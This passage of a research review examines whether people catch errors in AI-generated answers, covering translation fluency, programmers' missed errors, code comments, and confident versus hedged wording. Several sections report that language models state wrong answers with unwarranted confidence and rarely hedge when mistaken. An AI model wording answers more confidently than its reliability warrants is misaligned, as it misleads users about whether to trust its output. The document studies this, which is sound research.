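The evidence from jobs and papers compares the work of different people, but someone reading a chatbot's answer needs to know whether that model's wrong answers look different from its right ones. They might, because a model that lacks the facts could write at greater length, hedge more, or argue less coherently. The reversal in scientific papers also shows that a cue can change direction instead of becoming useless, and a reader who knows about the change can still use it.

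Readers can spot some errors from the text alone. For example, a reader who noticed the contradiction in ChatGPT's advice to the beginning programmer could have spotted the error without running the code. But ordinary polish seems to help readers little in judging correctness, given the near-zero correlation between relevancy and correctness in the Colombian legal answers.

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of error in 200 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as a technical check on a display of supporting evidence they had designed for readers. A stronger model judged 41 of the answers wrong. The researchers also drew five answers to each question from GPT-4o mini and counted how many pairs contradicted each other. Wrong answers were only slightly more likely to come from questions with more disagreement. Given one wrong answer and one right answer picked at random, the wrong one would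 come from the question with more disagreement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Disagreement among a model's repeated answers is a weak cue to whether an answer is correct. If the disagreement scores follow bell curves, the cue's sensitivity (d′) is about 0.36, far below the 1.39 of the hypothetical reader of polished text. It also can't catch an error that the model makes every time. A reader can't see the disagreement in a single answer, although she could ask the same question several times and compare the replies. Counting the web sources that seemed to support each claim did no better than chance overall, partly because many sources repeat popular misconceptions.

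Disagreement did much better on 50 questions about recent events, at 92%, but only three of those answers counted as wrong. The judging model had no reference answers for these questions, so it may also have missed some errors.

The same 200 answers show how easily a surface feature can look informative when it isn't. Answers to questions written to elicit common misconceptions averaged 98 words, and 25% were wrong. Answers to questions about recent events averaged 54 words, and 6% were wrong. The set with longer answers had a higher error rate, but the type of question could explain both differences. A fair test of length or hedging would compare right and wrong answers from one model to equally difficult questions. Even then, the result might apply only to that model, because developers can change how much a model writes and how often it hedges without changing its accuracy.

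## Do people accept wrong output because it reads well?

When polish is a poor guide to correctness, it does harm only if readers rely on it. Researchers studied this before ChatGPT's release, because machine translation systems already produced fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. In one small experiment, clumsy wording reduced trust in a translation system far more than wrong meaning did. Kabir and colleagues found that programmers missed many of the errors in ChatGPT's answers, but we can't tell from their study whether good writing was the reason. Later experiments suggest that readable comments make people use AI code more, and that programmers also miss many errors when there is no prose to mislead them.

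### Fluent translations with the wrong meaning

Translation researchers distinguish fluency, which is how well a translation reads in the new language, from adequacy, which is how faithfully it keeps the original meaning. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026), which describes a method for correcting machine translations, lists bad grammar, typos and the wrong level of formality as fluency errors. It lists dropped clauses, a lost "not" and "hot" translated as "cold" under accuracy, its word for adequacy. Suppose a leaflet warns patients not to take a tablet with milk. The translation "Tablet with milk not to take" reads badly but keeps the warning, while "Take the tablet with milk" reads well but reverses it, which could hurt someone.

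A person who can't read the original text can judge a translation only by its fluency. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) call translations "misleading" if they are fluent but wrong. Only about 1% of the segments translated by systems in a 2016 competition were misleading (434 of 43,911, where a segment is usually a single sentence). But a single misleading translation can cause serious harm. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated "good morning" as "attack them".

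Martindale and Carpuat expected a misleading translation to reduce trust in a system more than a clumsy one would. In an earlier experiment on recognising faces, people lost more trust in a system when they had accepted its wrong suggestion than when they had rejected it. A reader who believes a fluent translation and then learns that it was wrong is in a similar position to the people who accepted the wrong suggestion.

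In one study, 89 adults in the United States read five machine-translated news passages. After each passage, they rated their trust in the translation system, then read a human translation of the same passage and rated their trust again. Everyone saw good machine translations of the first three passages and the last. For the fourth, 29 people saw a good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one, and 28 saw one that was fluent but wrong.

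The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading translation lowered it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change among people who saw a good translation. This is surprising, because people in the misleading group also saw the correct human translation. Their average trust in the misleading translation itself was 3.00 before they saw the human one and 3.11 after.

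Perhaps many participants didn't notice that the two versions disagreed. Martindale and Carpuat used a comprehension question to check that participants had taken in the wrong meaning, but they didn't ask it again after showing the human translation. So we can't tell which participants missed the discrepancy and which saw it and didn't mind. Participants also had nothing at stake, and a patient about to take medication might read more carefully.

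This was a pilot study with only one example of each kind of bad translation. The clumsy example was so hard to follow that half of the people who had understood all the good passages answered its comprehension question wrongly. Participants may have rated the system lower because the translation was useless to them rather than because of its grammar. With only 28 people in the misleading group, the true drop in trust there could plausibly have been as large as about 0.8. The trust lost after the clumsy translation also recovered as soon as participants read the next good one.

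### When readers can check the original

Professional translators often do post-editing, correcting a machine's draft with the original text beside it. They can compare meanings, so their work is a better test of error detection. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) cites studies in which people who corrected machine translations without seeing the original produced worse texts than people who could see it. It also cites a suggestion by Castilho and colleagues that very fluent drafts can make post-editing more demanding and error-prone.

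Machine translations became more fluent when developers replaced statistical systems, which assembled translations from phrases they had seen before, with neural networks. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada (2019) repeated a 2014 experiment in which college students had corrected Google's statistical translation of a text, but gave his students Google's neural translation of the same text. They corrected a smaller share of the errors than the 2014 students had, although they reported about as much mental effort.

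Yet their finished translations contained fewer errors than those from 2014, because the neural draft had fewer to begin with. In a hypothetical case, an editor who fixes 15 of 20 errors leaves five, while one who fixes a smaller share, four of eight, leaves only four.

Yamada suggests that the neural system's errors were harder to correct because they resembled human ones. Smooth sentences may have hidden the mistakes. Or the neural system may have stopped making the easy mistakes, leaving those that would be hard to spot in any prose. The students in 2014 may also have differed from the later ones. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some editors a mistranslation in a smooth sentence and others the same mistranslation in a clumsy one.

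### ChatGPT's answers to programmers in 2023

Kabir and colleagues asked a similar question about ChatGPT in its first year. They chose 517 Stack Overflow questions, balanced across popular and obscure topics, older and newer questions, and three kinds of request (explaining a concept, doing a task and fixing a bug). They pasted each question into the free version of ChatGPT. They then labelled the answers sentence by sentence, comparing them with the human answer that the original asker had accepted and with other sources such as official documentation. The labelling took about 216 hours.

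The researchers found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. They counted an answer as incorrect if it contained a single mistake of fact, concept, code or terminology, so this figure includes some answers that were mostly right. They also classed 77% of the answers as verbose because they contained repeated, irrelevant or unneeded material. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, compared with 214 for the human answers.

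Conceptual errors were the most common, appearing in 54% of the incorrect answers. Kabir and colleagues used this label when ChatGPT had failed to understand the question, so such an answer may be no help even if few of its sentences are false. For example, one user asked why the file upload area on a web page wasn't working. ChatGPT's reply covered topics such as file paths and how to find a file on the computer. The human answer was to add a suitable identifier to the upload field in the page's code.

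The user study had 12 participants, 11 students and one professional software engineer, and used eight of the 517 questions, drawn at random. Participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the human answer to each question, in random order and without labels. They rated both, chose the one they preferred and guessed which came from ChatGPT. They could run code and search the web, but couldn't use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Each participant had 20 minutes in total.

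Across 56 pairs of ratings, the programmers mostly preferred the human answers to the AI ones. They rated the human answers more useful (4.2 out of 5, against 3.4) and more concise (4.2 against 3.7), and the two about equally comprehensive. They still missed 39% of the incorrect answers.

The researchers asked participants why they had missed errors. Seven of the 12 mentioned logical, insightful explanations and thorough, easy-to-read solutions. Six said they lacked expertise, and two said they trusted ChatGPT because it could imitate human answers. When asked what they looked for in an answer, ten named correctness as the main factor. Six mentioned the style of the language, though two of them preferred the casual style of the human answers. One programmer said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

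### Did style cause the missed errors?

Kabir and colleagues conclude that programmers overlooked errors in ChatGPT's answers because the answers were comprehensive, articulate and humanlike. Their finding that 77% of the ChatGPT answers programmers preferred were wrong seems to support this.

However, five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so people who ignored correctness would have picked wrong ones about 62.5% of the time. The programmers preferred ChatGPT about 20 times (the published share, 34.82% of 56 pairs, comes to 19.5, so it can't be a simple count). Of 20 choices, 77% is about 15 and 62.5% is 12 or 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also judged only about five of the eight questions each, so the share of wrong answers among those they judged may have differed from 62.5%.

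The figure is still not reassuring, because there is no sign that the programmers preferred ChatGPT mainly when it was right. If they had, fewer than 62.5% of their choices would have been wrong. Yet ten of the 12 said that correctness mattered most to them.

The finding that participants missed 39% of errors is harder to dismiss, but the study doesn't show that style was the cause because the researchers didn't vary it. Visual design is an unlikely cause because both answers had the same font, text size and code formatting. ChatGPT's answers still differed from the human ones in wording, structure, length, content and the kinds of mistakes they contained. A direct test would have rewritten the same wrong answers as hurried forum posts and compared how many errors people found in each version.

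Participants in Kabir and colleagues' study correctly identified ChatGPT's unlabeled answer about 81% of the time, often from its language and length, so their existing opinion of ChatGPT could have affected their ratings. They also had only 20 minutes for about five questions, which left roughly four minutes per question to read two answers, run any code and consult the documentation. They often missed errors when checking meant running a program or going through long documentation, which is what one would expect of people in a hurry, however the answers were written.

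The case for style therefore rests mainly on what the participants said afterwards, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. The students who rated rhyming sayings as more accurate denied that rhyme had affected their ratings. In this study, six programmers blamed their lack of expertise, which was the only stated reason the researchers could compare with the ratings. They found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it, though with so few participants the analysis could have missed a real one.

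### Correct code with and without comments

A fairer test keeps correctness the same and changes how readable the output is. Li, Treude and Turel (2025) did this in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* using code comments, which are plain-language notes that explain what the code does but don't affect how it runs.

The researchers gave 173 people with experience in the programming language JavaScript a short problem, such as removing duplicates from a sorted list. Participants first had up to ten minutes to write their own solution. They then saw a correct solution from GPT-4, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked. The researchers measured how closely the final code matched GPT-4's, using software that also detects plagiarism, rather than asking participants whether they had found the solution useful. The comparison ignored comments, so copying them did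 not raise the score.

Participants used more of GPT-4's code when it had comments, a difference that chance alone would produce about three times in 100. The effect was about the same for programmers with more and less expertise. Participants' stated trust in AI coding tools did not predict how much of the code they used, which is another reason to measure behavior instead of relying on self-reports.

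This experiment provides good evidence that readable presentation increases the use of AI code. But all the code was correct, so using more of it was usually sensible. Comments also add information and may have helped people understand why the code worked, so their effect isn't purely one of polish. GPT-4 wrote the two versions from different instructions, and the code itself may also have differed slightly. Li and colleagues recommend that developers of coding tools include comments to increase adoption, which would help only if the comments don't also increase the use of faulty code.

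### Errors that programmers miss without any prose

An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and stops the program if it isn't. Some researchers hope that people will review short assertions instead of long AI-written programs, which works only if people can tell a good assertion from a bad one. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) used both faulty and correct code in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*.

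The experiment used 26 short functions (programs that each do one job). OpenAI's models wrote one correct and one incorrect assertion for each function. Eighty-six programmers judged up to ten assertions each. They accepted 74% of the correct ones but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In one case, the function took two lists and returned the items that appeared in both, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable but kept duplicates from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it realised it was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function.

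Overall, programmers flagged 49% of wrong assertions and 26% of right ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.62 and a response bias (c) of roughly 0.33. They leaned towards accepting assertions, but their larger problem was that they had trouble telling right ones from wrong ones. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have caught about 62% of the wrong assertions but also rejected about 38% of the right ones.

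A fifth of the assertions had no comment, and the rest had one of four kinds. An exact comment described the assertion correctly, an over-specified one added a condition, an under-specified one left a condition out, and an incorrect one did both. Comments didn't help, even when they were exact, though the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that they would. Participants also spent longer on assertions with comments (roughly 105 to 115 seconds, against 94 for those without).

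Under-specified comments appear to have done some harm. Accuracy was 54% with them and 63% with no comment. However, accuracy with under-specified comments differed significantly only from accuracy with exact comments, and the researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons, so the result needs replicating. Participants were also more confident with an under-specified comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). For the two-list function, one such comment described the result as sorted and present in both lists but left out that its items must be unique. Nothing in that comment is false, and a reader might feel that she understands the code better after reading it.

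Comments did not change the gap between correct and incorrect assertions, so programmers also had trouble spotting wrong assertions that came without any prose. This weakens the case that ChatGPT's style made the 12 programmers miss errors, because people may miss a similar share in output that has no prose style. The two miss rates aren't directly comparable, though, because judging a dense line of logic is a different task from judging an answer with an explanation.

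Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people are inclined to accept what an AI system produces, or because it is harder to show that a line of logic is wrong than to see that it looks right. To reject an assertion with certainty, a programmer needs a counterexample, such as the list with two 1s. Programmers who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97.

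Ten other programmers talked through their reasoning as they judged five assertions each. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements. Seven of those 12 were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. One participant explained a verdict by saying "I can't think of how I'm not right". The researchers had chosen mostly functions that people had found hard. People may fall back on intuition when they are stuck, so intuition may be a symptom of difficulty as well as a cause of mistakes.

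These experiments vary the comments, and none varies how readable the code itself is while keeping its bugs the same. Comparisons of AI and human code do suggest that clean code isn't a reliable sign of secure code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found AI-written code broadly as readable overall as human code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared over 500,000 samples and found the AI code generally simpler and more repetitive, but with more high-risk security weaknesses. This result doesn't show that the simplest AI code is the least secure, or that reviewers overlook weaknesses because the code is simple.

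### How more accurate models change the picture

The 52% error rate is out of date because it describes GPT-3.5. When Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4 a random sample of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, it answered six correctly. Errors have not disappeared, though. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reviewed earlier studies and found that bugs were widespread, but those studies don't provide a single rate that could replace the 52%.

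The study's finding that 77% of the preferred ChatGPT answers were wrong depends heavily on how many of ChatGPT's answers were wrong to start with. If a newer model had got only one of the eight questions wrong, most of the preferred answers would have been right, even if the programmers were no better at judging them.

The share of errors that readers miss doesn't depend directly on the error rate, but it could still rise as models improve. A more accurate model may leave mainly subtle mistakes, as Google's neural system may have done for Yamada's students, and people who rarely find an error may stop looking for one. The 39% is therefore no more reliable as a current figure than the 52%.

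Suppose that in 2023, 52 out of 100 answers were wrong and readers missed 39% of those, or about 20. If a newer model gave ten wrong answers out of 100 and readers missed 70% of them, they would accept seven. Readers would catch a smaller share of the errors but be better off overall, as long as the remaining errors were no more harmful than the old ones and people didn't start relying on the model for riskier work.

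## Does confident wording make wrong answers more believable?

Readers believe an answer more when it sounds confident, though the wording is usually a poor guide to whether it is right. Tone is easier to isolate than most kinds of polish, because an experimenter can change "might" to "definitely" and leave nearly everything else the same. In such experiments, confident wording made readers believe answers more or report errors less often. Hedging with phrases such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure" can undo some of this effect, but it works best when the hedges appear mostly in wrong answers.

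### The model's confidence, the words and the reader

Researchers can use a language model's next-token probabilities to measure how strongly it favours an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) call this the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 100%. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own short answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

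Chatbot users normally don't see these numbers, so they estimate how likely an answer is to be right from how confident its wording sounds. In an illustration in the paper, the model's confidence in its answer is 46%, while a person who reads its explanation is 95% sure the answer is right.

A person's confidence, or a model's, is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 70% of the answers held with 70% confidence are right. Steyvers and colleagues sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

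calibration error = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence in group − share correct in group|

Someone can get a perfect score of 0 without knowing which answers are wrong, for example by being 75% sure of every answer from a source that is right 75% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, which is close to sensitivity in signal detection theory. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

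### How well readers judged ordinary explanations

In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations that GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini wrote in their usual style. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer to each was right. In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations with varied wording. The researchers used the results to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence.

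| | Model's own confidence | Readers, usual wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination (AUC, higher is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

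With the usual wording, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did not do significantly better. The models' probabilities contained much more information about which answers were wrong, but the wording conveyed little of it to readers.

Readers of the multiple-choice explanations were also overconfident, though the choice of questions may exaggerate this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, which made doubtful answers more common than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader who expected its normal accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for readers' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones, because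 that measure doesn't depend on how high their ratings were overall.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of their answers. They also varied the length, from a bare statement of about nine words to a full explanation with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. For all three models, readers' confidence in the answers rose with each step up in expressed certainty. It also rose with length, but the longest explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54, against 0.57 for the bare statements).

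The instructions sometimes changed more than the tone. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered A, velocity, when asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. Told to be unsure and brief, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities and gave D as the correct answer. A reader could lose confidence in that answer because it contradicts itself. However, 81 other people read versions in which the models had rewritten their usual explanations in each tone, which kept the reasoning closer to the original. For these readers, matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by similar amounts.

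Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, their rule called for unsure wording when the model's confidence was 65% or less, somewhat sure wording up to 75%, and sure wording above that. They then kept only the ratings where the reader had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen. By this estimate, matching closed about two-thirds of the gap between readers and model in telling right answers from wrong ones for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM 2. With matched wording, GPT-4o mini's readers had a smaller calibration error than the model itself.

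The estimates are probably a little optimistic, since the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still better than the 0.59 for its usual wording. Also, nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording was consistently reliable, and people who did might learn to rely more on its hedges.

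Matched wording helped people judge the model's answers but did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, presumably because a hint that A is wrong doesn't reveal whether B, C or D is right. Such a hint is more useful to a reader who can look things up. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

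### Flawed reasoning in three tones

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people noticed errors, whereas Steyvers and colleagues had asked how much people believed an answer. The researchers showed each of 800 online workers one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI system's step-by-step reasoning, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half the verdicts matched the judgement of the people who had labelled the scenarios, and half contradicted it.

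Some pieces of reasoning were sound, and the researchers planted one error in each of the others. The error was either an omitted step that the verdict depended on, a reversal of a claim made elsewhere in the reasoning, or a hallucinated detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Separately, the researchers gave each piece a hedged tone ("might", "perhaps"), a neutral one ("likely", "suggests") or a confident one ("definitely", "it is evident that"). The versions were nearly the same length. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

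| | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |
| Hedged tone | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral tone | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident tone | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported errors less often when the tone was confident than when it was hedged, by about 10 percentage points. The researchers assigned the tones at random, and neither agreement nor trust changed significantly with tone, so the drop did not merely accompany agreement. The drop was largest for omissions, where the reader has to notice something missing.

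It is less clear that confident tone made people worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. The figures for the three tones apparently include responses to sound reasoning, because they average 46%, which is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). Some of the drop could therefore be in false alarms, where people called sound reasoning flawed. The averages can't separate a loss of ability to spot flaws from a lower tendency to call any reasoning flawed.

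The lack of change in trust is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a small change in the average could come from a large change in a few readers. People who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who reported the error trusted it much less (1.99). If 10% more people miss an error, and each therefore trusts the system about 1.1 points more, average trust rises by only about 0.1. The actual difference between the hedged and confident tones was 0.14, which an experiment of this size couldn't distinguish from chance.

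The verdict mattered more than the tone. When the reasoning was sound, 4% of people reported an error if it led to the expected verdict and 27% if it led to the opposite one. Some of the 27% may have been right, since reasoning that ends in a verdict most people reject probably has a weak step. Moral questions leave more room for such disagreement than factual questions with known answers, so tone might have a different effect on factual ones.

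### "I'm not sure, but…"

An earlier experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on factual questions. It gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to answer with a quick web search. Most participants saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, labeled "AI system A". Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could also use any other source.

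One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For two other groups, the researchers added a hedge to the start of half the answers, chosen at random regardless of whether they were right. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and the other saw impersonal ones ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…"). A fourth group saw no AI answers. Because every question had only two possible answers, the share of people whose final answer matched the AI's can be calculated from the accuracy figures that Kim and colleagues report.

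| Group | Same answer as the AI when it was wrong | Same answer as the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 67% | 89% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 60% | 89% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 52% | 90% |
| No AI answers | 35% | 78% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 15 points and did no overall harm when the AI was right. They also raised overall accuracy from 64% to 73%, a statistically significant gain. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people accepted far more wrong answers than the group without AI gave on its own. That group had the highest accuracy (74%), though an AI that was right more than half the time might well have helped.

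Individual hedges did reduce agreement with right answers, though the group averages hide this. A first-person hedge lowered agreement by 3 or 4 points when the answer was right and by 8 when it was wrong. An impersonal hedge lowered it by about 12 points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 without hedges), and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". A company that wants people to return to its chatbot therefore has a reason to avoid such phrases, even if they make users more accurate.

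### Why hedges need to fall on wrong answers

If a chatbot opened every answer with "I'm not sure", the phrase would give readers no information about which answers were wrong. Like any general warning, it would make them more willing to object to answers (a lower c) without making them better at telling wrong answers from right ones (d′).

Hedges placed at random should do much the same, and the data from Kim and colleagues partly support this. If disagreeing with the AI counts as flagging its answer as wrong, people who saw first-person hedges objected more readily to hedged answers (c was about 0.6 with a hedge and 0.8 without) but were no better at judging them (d′ was about 1.3 in both cases). With impersonal hedges, d′ was lower for hedged answers (0.9 against 1.2), though the estimates are rough.

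Sensitivity did differ between groups, with a d′ of about 0.76 for people who saw no hedges and about 1.24 for people who saw first-person hedges on half the answers. The hedges were random, so they can't have shown which answers were wrong, but they may have prompted people to check. In the first-person group, 34% reported doing their own web search when an answer was hedged and 23% when it wasn't, compared with 19% in the group without hedges. The hedges may also have made people more careful with unhedged answers, since they accepted fewer of the wrong ones. So an uninformative hedge can raise sensitivity indirectly if it leads readers to check and they have a way to do so. It is doubtful that this would last, because someone who had checked fifty hedged answers and found them no worse than the rest would have good reason to stop checking.

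*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares perfect hedges with realistic ones in a study where people judged an AI system's contributions to a shared task. In the perfect-hedge condition, the researchers knew which contributions were wrong and hedged exactly those. Acceptance of wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right ones changed from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be chance. By the same calculation as before, d′ rose from about 0.6 to about 1.1.

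No real system can identify its own errors perfectly. In another condition, the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, and it hedged 29 wrong contributions and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the 29 wrong ones fell by about 16 points, which could be chance, while acceptance of the 13 right ones fell from 87% to 49%. If each contribution counts equally, the hedges led readers to reject about as many additional right contributions as wrong ones. Readers also accepted slightly more of the errors that had no hedge (62%, up from 56%), perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as a sign that the contribution was right.

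More detailed displays of uncertainty carry a similar risk. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Marking uncertainty about the relations within an answer made people click on fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they relied on the display instead of checking the answer themselves.

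### Do models hedge when they are wrong?

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that the models it tested hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the others. But about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a reader who trusted every answer that sounded sure would have accepted most of the errors. Overall, the wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56).

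The models did especially badly on questions that lacked necessary context. A question like "Who won the final?", with no sport or year, requires a model to guess what the user means. In 471 attempted answers to such questions, the models stated their assumption or mentioned the missing context only 27 times. More than half the answers were wrong, and the models hedged these about as rarely as they hedged wrong answers to complete questions.

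Asking a model how sure it is doesn't necessarily help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. Park and colleagues examined how six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, explained moral judgements. Words of certainty appeared in roughly 35% to 50% of the explanations and words of doubt in 24% to 48%. These figures are weak evidence about everyday use because some of the prompts explicitly asked the models to state how certain they were. They also don't show whether the models hedged more when their explanations were weaker.

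Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's words might sound more certain than its probabilities warrant. Human raters may have rewarded convincing explanations during training. Alternatively, the cause may be that the model writes its answer first. Once it has written "B", the most probable continuation is an argument for B. If the second explanation is right, a model that gave its reasons before its answer might sound less certain when the reasons were weak. They did not test either explanation.

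Better wording could help readers only as far as the model has information about which of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' confidence signals typically reach an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. That is well above the 0.56 for unprompted hedges, so models probably have more information about their errors than their wording conveys, although the two figures come from different questions and models. The signals are still far from perfect. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. If it hedged its doubtful answers instead, it would attach a warning to most of what it got right, and readers might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

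## Do long, well-formatted or finished-looking answers get checked less?

The evidence on length, layout and finish is weaker than the evidence on tone because they are harder to vary on their own. A longer answer usually contains more information and takes longer to read, and people ask for a finished report for different reasons than they ask for a quick reply. In one small experiment, people missed most of the errors in both the shortest and the longest answers. In another, the layout people liked best was one of the worst for finding errors. References raise trust slightly, although few readers look at them. People who have a chatbot produce a document or a program question the output less in the conversation, but they may check it elsewhere.

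### Length

Length could make errors either harder or easier to catch. A reader who has five minutes and needs one minute per claim can check every claim in an answer with five claims, and only a quarter of them in an answer with 20. But a longer answer also gives her more chances to notice something that doesn't fit, such as ChatGPT's remark that the condition in its own fix "is not possible".

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, predicted that people would judge medium-length answers most accurately, because in an earlier study of note-taking, a moderate amount of AI help had led to better test results than a lot of it. To test this, they gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess job applicants. Each problem came with a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from OpenAI's GPT-5,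 and participants said whether the response was correct.

One problem included the statement that free speech is important in modern society and that a country which dictates opinions by law can't be called a democracy. The question was whether this assumes that free speech hasn't always been important to democracy. GPT-5 wrote that the statement concerns only the present, and correctly concluded that it doesn't need the assumption. For seven other problems, the researchers kept the AI's reasoning but reversed its conclusion, so that the two contradicted each other.

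The outputs ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length. The table gives their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that people judged wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right outputs that people judged right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

People rejected about 25% of the wrong short outputs and about 28% of the right ones, so they couldn't tell wrong from right. Their ability to tell the difference (d′) was roughly 1.0 for medium outputs and 0.3 for long ones. Perhaps short outputs contain too little reasoning for the contradiction to show, and readers of long ones lose track of the reasoning before they reach the conclusion.

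That explanation may be unnecessary, because the differences could come from the problems themselves. Each problem had only one output, so nobody saw the same error in both a short and a long version. The three groups averaged just over two wrong outputs each, seven in total, so one or two easy problems in the medium group could produce much the same result. The statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty, but it had very few problems from which to estimate them. The intervals for wrong outputs are also wide enough to overlap.

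The longest output in the experiment was 150 words, which is shorter than the average ChatGPT answer that Kabir and colleagues collected in 2023 (266 tokens, or about 200 words). The experiment therefore can't show what happens when an answer fills several screens.

The planted errors were also unusual in that a reader could find them by comparing the conclusion with the reasoning, without knowing anything about the subject. Some participants did this, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A false date in the middle of a long answer would be harder to find this way, because the surrounding text might not contradict it.

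Friedman and colleagues didn't record how long people spent on each output, so their results measure error detection and are only weak evidence about checking. In a better design, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations for the same questions and found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Neither experiment suggests that extra length helps readers find errors. The evidence that medium length is best is much weaker.

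### Layout

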